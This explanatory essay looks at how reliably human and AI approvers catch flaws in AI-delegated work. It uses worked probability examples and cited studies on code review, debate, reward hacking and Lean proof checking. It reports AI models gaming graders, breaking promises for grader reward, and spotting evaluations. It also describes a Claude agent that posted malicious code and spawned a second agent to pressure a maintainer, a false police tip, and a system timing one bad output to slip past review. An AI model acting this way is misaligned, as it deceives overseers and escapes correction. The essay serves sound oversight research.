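4. Does anything search for outputs that pass review?

### Harm that nobody can undo

Even a 10 percent chance of a slip is far too high if one slip is a disaster. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano drew in 2021. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of bad decisions can do only a small amount of damage. More exactly, the stakes are low if *ρ* × *k* is small compared with everything at stake, where *ρ* is the most damage a single decision can do and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it.

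If the parts company's agent writes product descriptions, a bad one might cost at most $200 in returned goods. If staff correct the agent after every 50 descriptions, it can do at most $10,000 of damage between corrections. The company can afford to learn from mistakes of that size, but not from a decision that could bankrupt it.

An approver is much more likely to prevent harm when it takes several slips. In the example, one slip occurs on average, even if nobody ever stops the system. The chance of at least three slips is 8 percent, and the chance of at least five is 0.4 percent. So an approver who would probably fail to prevent a single slip could still be good enough if serious harm took five.

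This calculation treats slips as unrelated accidents. Buhl and colleagues instead assume that the remaining errors do as much harm as they could, as if a hostile system had coordinated them, because nobody can tell where the review fails. They also acknowledge that checking claims individually may miss errors that are harmful only in combination.

Restoring a system doesn't always reverse the harm. A company can restore yesterday's version of its website in a minute, but it can't recall customer records that a stranger has already copied. An agent may also act before anyone reviews its final output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people therefore have to supervise agents while they work. That seems right for agents with access to live systems. If an agent can only propose changes, reviewing the proposal is enough to prevent this kind of early harm.

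### What happens after a catch

An organization can respond only to the errors it sees. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses this using the number of outputs *V*, the chance *p* that an output contains an error, and the chance *d* that a reviewer detects the error. Reviewers catch *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*), which are nine and one in the example. If the approver sends each bad output back for correction and otherwise continues as before, catching the nine errors does not help prevent the one that is missed.

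Staff can search past work to correct some of what the approver missed. The first catch comes after about 1,100 outputs on average, and there is a 10 percent chance that a slip came before it. If staff search the earlier outputs for the same flaw and find it 90 percent of the time, the chance of an undiscovered slip drops to 1 percent. They may well do better than the original review, because they now know what to look for. But the search only limits harm that is still reversible or hasn't happened yet.

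Stopping works best when the harmful outputs share one cause, such as a misunderstood instruction. If ten harmful outputs have ten unrelated causes, removing one cause leaves the other nine. A shared cause is dangerous when it defeats several of the defender's layers, but here it helps the approver, because catching one harmful output can lead to removing the cause of them all.

Stopping the system also has a drawback, because approvers reject sound outputs by mistake. If the approver wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, there are about 100 false rejections alongside the nine correct ones, which is Axelsson's base-rate problem again. A company that stopped its AI system for a full investigation after each rejection would do so about 109 times. It needs a quick way to confirm which rejections are correct, and the system may produce more slips while the company checks.

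Naito argues that better AI won't necessarily make review safer, because people will use it to produce more. Suppose the system becomes half as likely to produce a harmful output but produces five times as many outputs. It then produces 25 harmful outputs instead of ten, and at the same catch rate the approver misses an average of 2.5 instead of one. If the extra work lowers the catch rate to 70 percent, the approver misses an average of 7.5.

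The argument is weaker if the first catch ends the problem. The chance of a slip before that catch is one minus the catch rate, however many outputs follow. More output then hurts mainly by tiring the approver, which in this case raises the chance of a slip from 10 to 30 percent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this effect with two automatic guards that decide when to ask a person for approval. The guard that asks more often can produce the worse outcome, because the person is used to clicking "Approve" by the time a dangerous request arrives. This result comes from a model and was not measured in people.

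### Flaws the approver can't see

An approver with a 90 percent catch rate may have a 90 percent chance of catching each harmful output, or may catch nearly all flaws of some kinds and hardly any of others. Suppose nine of the ten harmful outputs have flaws the approver understands and catches 99 percent of the time. The tenth has a flaw from a field the approver barely knows, and the approver catches such flaws 9 percent of the time. The overall catch rate is still 90 percent, and the approver still misses one harmful output on average.

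Stopping after a catch now helps much less. If each stop removes only the kind of flaw the approver caught, the chance of a slip is about 58 percent instead of 10 percent. The nine familiar flaws produce plenty of warnings, but those warnings don't reveal the flaw that slips through.

A second approver doesn't help much either if both approvers have the same gap in ability. When each catches 90 percent of harmful outputs, adding the second cuts the average number of slips only from one to 0.83, compared with 0.1 if their misses were independent. The company would do better to hire somebody who knows the unfamiliar field.

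Hiring more approvers can help with a shortage of time, but not if no person has the necessary ability. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions: using limited human oversight effectively, which concerns the approver's time, and supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task needs, which concerns the approver's ability.

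In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue about an answer and a person judges the argument, which may be easier than judging the answer directly. If a debater points out a flaw the approver would have missed, the approver only has to confirm it. But a debater has to find the flaw first, and Buhl and colleagues describe "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. They hope that a newer form of debate avoids this problem, but they don't think anyone can yet use debate to make a strong case for a system's safety. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found progress on such methods in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

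Independence also matters when developers use people's judgments to train a system. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors by human judges to average out during training, but not systematic ones. A tired judge may overlook a bad calculation that other judges will penalize, but if all the judges believe a false claim, training will consistently reward it.

### Pressure toward outputs that pass

In computer security, an attacker looks for the defender's mistakes. When a person approves an AI system's work, there may be no attacker. Harmful outputs can come from unintentional error, from training that rewards approval, or from a system that aims to get something past the approver, and the same catch rate means something different in each case.

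If an AI system's errors are unintentional, nothing steers them toward what the approver tends to miss. The AI and the approver may still make the same mistake on a hard task, as the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. But as long as the work stays similar, the share of past errors the approver caught should be a fair guide to the share they will catch in the future.

Training can change this without any bad intent. Developers reward outputs that score well on some measure, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes most of these measures as proxies. For example, passing a set of tests is a proxy for working code. A system can learn to score well on the proxy without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

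In the example with two kinds of flaw, suppose developers penalize every output that the approver rejects, and this eliminates the nine familiar flaws but leaves the unfamiliar one. Harmful outputs fall by 90 percent and catches by 99 percent, but slips fall only from 1 to 0.91. The system is safer, but by much less than the drop in rejections suggests, and the approver has lost nearly all warning. If flaws that look like good work also earn approval, training may make them more common. With five per 10,000 outputs instead of one, an average of 4.6 would slip through, and the approver would catch fewer than one in every two runs.

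Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned about this pressure in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he described such training as a temporary fix, because it rewards a high score rather than real help and AI systems are learning to game the grading. He also said that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Christiano does think better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping far more capable systems under control.

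An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI supports part of this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes its grader rewards. These usually lead to the same behavior, because graders usually reward what developers intend. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, and the other implied that it rewards honesty. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

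| Version of OpenAI's o3 model | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed about the grader. These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe a released product. The experiment also tested only whether a model follows its grader, not whether it can fool one. Still, it is good evidence that training can produce a system that aims for the grader's approval. If the grader is flawed, such a system will pursue answers that look correct to the grader, even when they are wrong.

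The parts company's administrator isn't the grader from training, so flaws that fooled the grader won't always fool the administrator. The pressure carries over to the extent that the two overlook the same things. If the developers used human ratings, many of the flaws the raters missed may be ones that people in general tend to miss. If the developers used automatic tests, an administrator who relies on the same tests will miss the same flaws.

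There is less evidence about intent. In October 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described a few studies in which models recognized an evaluation and gave outputs that misled the evaluators. Most of this evidence came from laboratories. The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use. Field recounts a case from outside the laboratory that Christiano described in Toronto. During a safety evaluation, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software, and a human maintainer stood in its way. The agent then created a second agent that posed as a user and tried to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The first agent's actions were aimed at the approver's decision, whether or not "intent" is the right word for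 this.

A system that aims at the approver's slips could behave well 9,999 times and put all its effort into one bad output with a single faint sign. The approver in the earlier example would miss that sign 80 percent of the time, whatever the catch rate on ordinary errors. But if one catch leads the system's developers to shut it down and examine everything it has done, it can't keep trying as an anonymous attacker can. That risk might deter a system with a goal, though it wouldn't prevent honest errors. A firm response to catches therefore matters even more if intent is a real possibility.

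### A code change, a research report and a payment

The four questions give different answers for three kinds of work that the parts company might delegate to an AI agent.

| Question | Code change | Research report | Large payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one slip do irreversible harm? | Yes, if it exposes data | Only through a decision based on the report | Yes |
| Does a catch lead to a stop and a search? | Yes, with good records | Often late | Too late for money already sent |
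| Are misses independent? | Partly, because tests and people miss different flaws | Often not | Mostly, if the approver can check the facts elsewhere |
| What searches for slips? | Attackers, perhaps training | Perhaps training | Fraudsters |

Which version applies to the code change depends largely on when the approver reviews it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a human reviewer may see too little, arrive too late or lack the authority to stop the work. It describes a website whose AI agents can only propose changes in a fixed format and can't publish a page or write to the live database. A rejected change then does no harm, and records of every change make it easy to search for similar mistakes. But if the approver misses an error, attackers will search the published website for it, even if the AI made it by accident. The intruder's dilemma therefore favors the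 approver before publication, but the company faces the defender's dilemma again afterward.

Errors are less obvious in a research report. Suppose the agent reports that a cheaper steel is strong enough for a machine part. The administrator reading it may not know that the agent used the wrong test for metal fatigue, and the parts may take two years to break. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that do safety research. On tasks that are hard to supervise, human approval doesn't indicate that the work is correct, and developers can end up relying on work with unnoticed systematic errors when they decide to release a dangerous system.

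Buhl and colleagues are more hopeful about a similar case. In their hypothetical setup, an AI agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data center with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. They use the paper only if it passes all of several debates. If each debate misses a false paper 30 percent of the time, five independent debates let through only 0.2 percent of false papers. If each also passes a sound paper 95 percent of the time, the developers discard 23 percent of sound papers. But a false paper passes all five debates if no debater can find its flaw.

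The two views differ partly over how the report is used afterward. If the parts company orders a few samples and tests them, a wrong report does little harm and the test may reveal the mistake. If it ships 50,000 parts on the strength of the report, the stakes are high, even though the report itself had no direct effect. A company can therefore lower the stakes by testing the report's main claim before making a decision it can't reverse.

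The defender's dilemma holds almost completely for a large payment. If the agent prepares a $400,000 transfer to a forged account and the approver accepts it, anything the approver catches later won't bring the money back. The remedy is to have fewer such decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people can't approve every action when an agent takes long sequences of them. It recommends deciding when to involve a person based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes an automatic rule of this kind, which favors safer actions as the risk increases.

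If only 100 of the 10,000 outputs are large payments and the company can afford to lose the rest, the chance that a harmful large payment gets through is about 1 percent at the same catch rate, down from 63 percent for a harmful output of any size. An approver with only 100 payments to check can also call each supplier on a known phone number, which reveals a forged account even if the invoice looks convincing. Holding transfers for two days would give the company time to cancel one if it discovered a problem late. The 1 percent figure holds only if harmful payments are as rare among the large ones as among the small, but fraudsters prefer large payments.

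## How well people catch flaws in AI work, and what helps

The approver in the previous examples caught 90 percent of harmful outputs. Experiments with programmers suggest this rate is optimistic. Measured detection rates range from 3 to 81 percent, depending on the flaw and whether the reviewer was looking for anything like it.

### Planted flaws in code

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that let users register for a web service. The researchers had planted two flaws. One wrote the user's password and email address to a log file whenever the database reported an error. The other scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Some participants got no special instructions, while others learned that the researchers were interested in security problems.

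In an earlier experiment, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*) gave 146 people a change to a program that manages employees' vacations. For 80 of them, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability, a textbook flaw in which the program pastes whatever a user types into a database command, so the user can alter the command. For the other 66, the program accepted a negative number that worked to the user's advantage. The researchers then told everyone that the code had a vulnerability and let those who had missed it look again.

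| Planted flaw | Found without a prompt | Found with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Password written to a log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%), different people |
| Passwords scrambled with MD5 | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%), different people |
| Negative number accepted | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%), after a second look |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%), after a second look |

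*Less is More* reports that telling people to look for security problems raised the share who found them from 12 to 54 percent, averaged over the two flaws. This is a very large effect for one sentence of instructions. The paper says these people were eight times as likely to find a problem, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the share who found one was about four and a half times as large. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the results further, even when it had only seven items, all relevant to the code.

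A prompt seems to help mainly with attention. Unprompted reviewers who missed the log flaw most often said they had been concentrating on something else. The one unprompted reviewer who found it worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about this mistake. But a prompt can't supply missing knowledge. After the warning, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the less familiar negative-number flaw. Some of the others mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

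Prompting also affects how many reviewers a company needs. If reviewers missed flaws independently, a company would need about 75 unprompted reviewers to have a 90 percent chance of finding the log flaw, but only four prompted ones. A group of 75 people all thinking about code structure would probably do worse than that, because their misses have a common cause.

In both experiments, volunteers reviewed unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, and 357 of the 522 people who opened the task with the log and MD5 flaws didn't finish it. Two security engineers who tried that task beforehand found both flaws, so a company's own reviewers might do much better, at least on flaws they know. But if prompted reviewers typically catch 46 percent of inconspicuous flaws, even a company that ends the problem at the first catch has a 54 percent chance of a slip, instead of the 10 percent calculated earlier.

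### Reviewing what an AI wrote

People in those experiments knew that reviewing was their whole task, but programmers working with an AI assistant have to review its code while trying to get something else done. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports on 14 observed coding sessions of this kind. In only two did the programmer catch a security problem that the instructions hadn't mentioned. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 43 percent.

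Of 14 programmers, one noticed that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could edit another person's profile by changing a number. Another asked the AI whether there were further security concerns and learned from its answer that attackers could overload the service. The other 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

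Asking an AI to review its own code takes little effort, and there is some evidence that it works. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that they had proved vulnerable and asked the model that wrote each one to review its security. The models recognized 70 of them as vulnerable, or 79 percent, and missed the other 19. Like the human reviewers, the models evidently knew more about security than they applied without a prompt. The 79 percent figure doesn't measure how often they would also have called sound programs vulnerable.

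### Twice as much work to approve

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. Ten months later, the average had risen from 21 to 44 a month per active developer, and AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

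| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Because the company also had more developers, the total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Together, reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

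The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, didn't rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a wave of broken features would have forced people to undo them. It is weak evidence about mistakes that are easy to miss, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting a change. A password in a log file, for example, can sit there for years without breaking anything. If flaws became twice as common and people became half as likely to notice each one, the revert rate would stay the same. He and colleagues similarly note that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain, and they describe the company as close to a best case for AI adoption.

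The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but gave twice as many approvals without comment. A company can't tell from its records whether approval has become a habit, because a reviewer who reads the code closely and finds nothing to say leaves the same silent approval as one who reads nothing. The same difficulty arises when an agent asks permission for each action. If it asks 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the person approves about 999 harmless requests over five working days for each one they should refuse.

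AI-written code gets somewhat less review elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looked at public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no sign of AI use. For changes with signs of AI use, the share was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so it may come more from who uses AI than from how reviewers treat AI-written code.

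The number of AI-written bug reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small program, each report takes half an hour to check, and one in 20 is real. The volunteer spends ten hours checking reports for every real bug, and plausible writing makes the false ones slower to dismiss. The maintainer can shift this work back to the people sending reports by accepting only those that include a test that makes the program fail. Mozilla's search for bugs in Firefox became practical in much the same way, because the AI model had to reproduce a bug before anybody read about it.

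### A catch after two months

People may also notice a harmful action only long after it happens. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. According to an October 2026 report in Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. Discovering it was useful because Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

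A delay like this removes much of that value. In the earlier example, stopping at the first catch limited the chance of a slip to 10 percent. Suppose instead that the company takes two months to act on its first catch, and the system produces another 20,000 outputs in that time, with the same error rate and approver. The chance of at least one slip is then 88 percent.

For the same reason, delaying an action helps only if people find the problem before the delay ends. A two-day delay is useful against a forged invoice, which one phone call can expose. But if some kinds of mistakes are discovered at a constant rate and take two months to find on average, the same delay would stop only about 3 percent of them. A company that can't wait longer has to make the action reversible instead, for example by making sure it can recall a shipment of machine parts.

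### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

Automated reviewers took over much of the work at the company He and colleagues studied, so their accuracy matters. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI attackers hid working exploits in changes to real software, and AI models reviewed the changes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85 percent of the attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 88 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol 91 percent. These rates are higher than any in the human experiments, but the tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough.

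Many of the misses happened because the model reviewing the code skipped the relevant lines or didn't run the program. For one of the two main types of attack, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never looked at the lines containing the attack in more than a third of the reviews where they missed it. For the other type, Opus 4.8 caught 94 percent of attacks when it ran the code and about 70 percent when it only read it. A company can prevent some of these misses by requiring the reviewer to open every changed line and run the program.

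Safety also depends on what happens after a reviewer rejects a change. When GPT-6-Sol missed an attack, it had usually rejected the change but then edited the wrong part of the code, so the exploit still worked. It approved only 21 percent of the attacks it missed, or about 2 percent of all attacks. The two Claude models approved about four in five of the attacks they missed, or 10 to 12 percent of all attacks. GPT-6-Sol would therefore be much safer than the Claude models if the company discarded rejected changes, but only slightly safer if it let the reviewer repair them.

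A second AI reviewer helps to the extent that it misses different things. On one type of attack the three models' misses overlapped only a little, with a kappa of at most 0.24. On the other, the two Claude models shared blind spots. If two reviewers each miss a fraction *p* of attacks and their misses agree with kappa *κ*, the chance that both miss the same attack is

*p*² + *κp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 12 percent, this gives 1.4 percent for independent reviewers, 4 percent for a kappa of 0.24, and about 10 percent for a kappa of 0.8. Even slight agreement nearly triples the number of attacks that get past both reviewers. The second reviewer is clearly worth having at a kappa of 0.24 but almost useless at 0.8, so a company choosing a second model should test whether it makes the same mistakes as the first, as well as how many it makes.

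AI reviewers can find problems that people wouldn't look for. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several said the AI had gone through a paper's published code and found errors. One wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code", although the error, if real, undermined the paper's core data. But another admitted to not having read all the code and so couldn't be certain the AI was right, and some comments mention checking the AI's claim with Claude Code, another AI tool. That may well be a sensible way to check, but the person's approval then adds little independent evidence, because the second tool may share the first reviewer's mistakes.

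### Measuring the approver

A company can measure how well its approvers catch flaws by planting some and counting how many are caught, as Braz and colleagues did. If an administrator at the parts company catches 45 of 50 planted flaws, the administrator's true catch rate for such flaws is probably between 78 and 97 percent. The tests may also keep approvers alert, since otherwise only one in 1,000 outputs they see would be harmful. Someone has to keep a list of the planted flaws and remove any that the approvers miss, so that the test itself doesn't let a flaw through.

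The result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. The SQL injection and the negative number both came from a failure to check input and had similar fixes, yet reviewers found one about three times as often as the other. An administrator who scores 90 percent on familiar flaws may still miss most unfamiliar ones.

Random deep checks, by contrast, sample the flaws the system really produces. The company picks some accepted outputs at random and has an expert examine each for a day. If 1 percent of accepted outputs are harmful and the expert always recognizes them, 100 deep checks have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and 300 have a 95 percent chance. As with a randomized patrol, nobody can predict which outputs will be checked, which matters if something is trying to avoid the checks.

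Finding rare flaws with random checks takes too much work. In the earlier example, about one output in 10,000 was a slip. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than that, the expert would have to examine about 30,000 outputs and find no slips, and that is three times as many outputs as the system produced. Random checks can therefore show that an AI system's work is decent on the whole, but not that it is safe to let the system do something irreversible.

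### One false step in a long argument

Length alone makes a flaw in an argument harder to catch. If an AI system supports its conclusion with 1,000 steps and one is false, a person who checks 50 of them at random has a 5 percent chance of reading the false one. In debate, a second AI system is supposed to point to the false step, so the person has to check only that one. Debate fails for the obfuscated arguments that Buhl and colleagues describe, where neither system can locate the flaw.

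They are hopeful about a newer form of debate, prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it never has to say where the flaw is.

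The guarantee requires a stable argument, meaning one where small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential isn't stable. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9 percent likely to be true, the whole chain has a 37 percent chance of holding. If each step is 99.99 percent likely, the chance is 90 percent. No estimator could reliably tell a 99.9 percent step from a 99.99 percent one. Scientific arguments that draw on several separate lines of evidence meet the stability condition better than mathematical proofs do. For proofs, the alternative is to have a computer check every step.

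### Checking 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude and published it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence that the proof was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

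If an AI wrote the code, it isn't enough that Lean accepts it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, had set out four tests for such proofs just over a week earlier, and the communities applied them.

1. Is the statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement and not a similar-looking one?
4. Do proof checkers accept every step?

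The statement is short. The zeta function takes a complex number *s* and returns another. In Lean, the hypothesis is that if the function returns zero for *s*, and *s* isn't 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. This wording was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, where experts had examined it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German news report, points out that Alpöge therefore couldn't have tailored it to the proof.

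For the third test, members of the community put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Somebody also had to check the axioms, the assumptions that a proof may use without justification, because anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depended on only the three standard axioms.

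The last test relies on the kernel, the small program inside Lean that has to approve every proof, and on separate checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages. One of these, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another, con-leche, took just over three. All of them worked on an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code. Dozens of people compiled the library themselves and got the same exported file, which helps answer any concern that Claude Code is too close to the proof's origin. Anyone whose computer has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the checks.

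The usual positions of attacker and defender are reversed here. The AI had to get every step right, because a correct checker would have rejected the proof for a single invalid step anywhere in the 17 million lines.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that people found a spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one do so without being asked. Using several checkers helps if they have different bugs, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to count on that completely. Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Like the proofs about the seL4 microkernel,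 this reduces how much has to be trusted. Con-leche still depends on its compiler and hardware, but for a false proof to get past every checker, a failure there would have to fool the others in the same way.

Checking what a theorem's statement means is harder to delegate. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the release's theorems and argues that no machine can check whether they mean what mathematicians mean. The release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, and Alpöge's code supplied its own wording for those. Two of these statements depend on a strict inequality. They would be false if it allowed a real part of exactly zero, because some of these functions have zeros there. Such a mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody could prove the result. A condition that excluded too much would be worse, because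 it would leave a true theorem that was weaker than people thought.

Even a perfect check doesn't explain the proof. KIberblick noted two days after the release that nobody understood the proof yet. This doesn't affect whether the hypothesis is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere will have to read at least some of it.

### Work without an exact statement

Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anybody proved it. Even in mathematics, such agreement doesn't always come first. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by one of its models, and only about 45 percent came with any Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Xena warned in November that in many cases where there was code, nobody had systematically applied the four tests to it.

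Most of what an approver sees has no agreed specification. Whether the steel is strong enough depends on which loads the part will carry, for how long, and how often it may fail. Nobody at the parts company has written all of that down, and nobody knows some of it. A programmer could state exactly what the agent's web page should contain, but whether customers will understand the page is a matter of judgment. The false police tip didn't violate any specification. A rule against sending anything to real websites would have covered it, but people had to think of that rule first.

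The company can still separate out the requirements that can be stated exactly. A program can check that the server hands out only files from the picture folder, or that the account number on a payment matches the one on file for that supplier. It can check all 10,000 outputs without tiring, which leaves the approver more time for the rest. The approver has to remember how little the program checked, because it would pass a payment to the right account for parts that nobody ordered.
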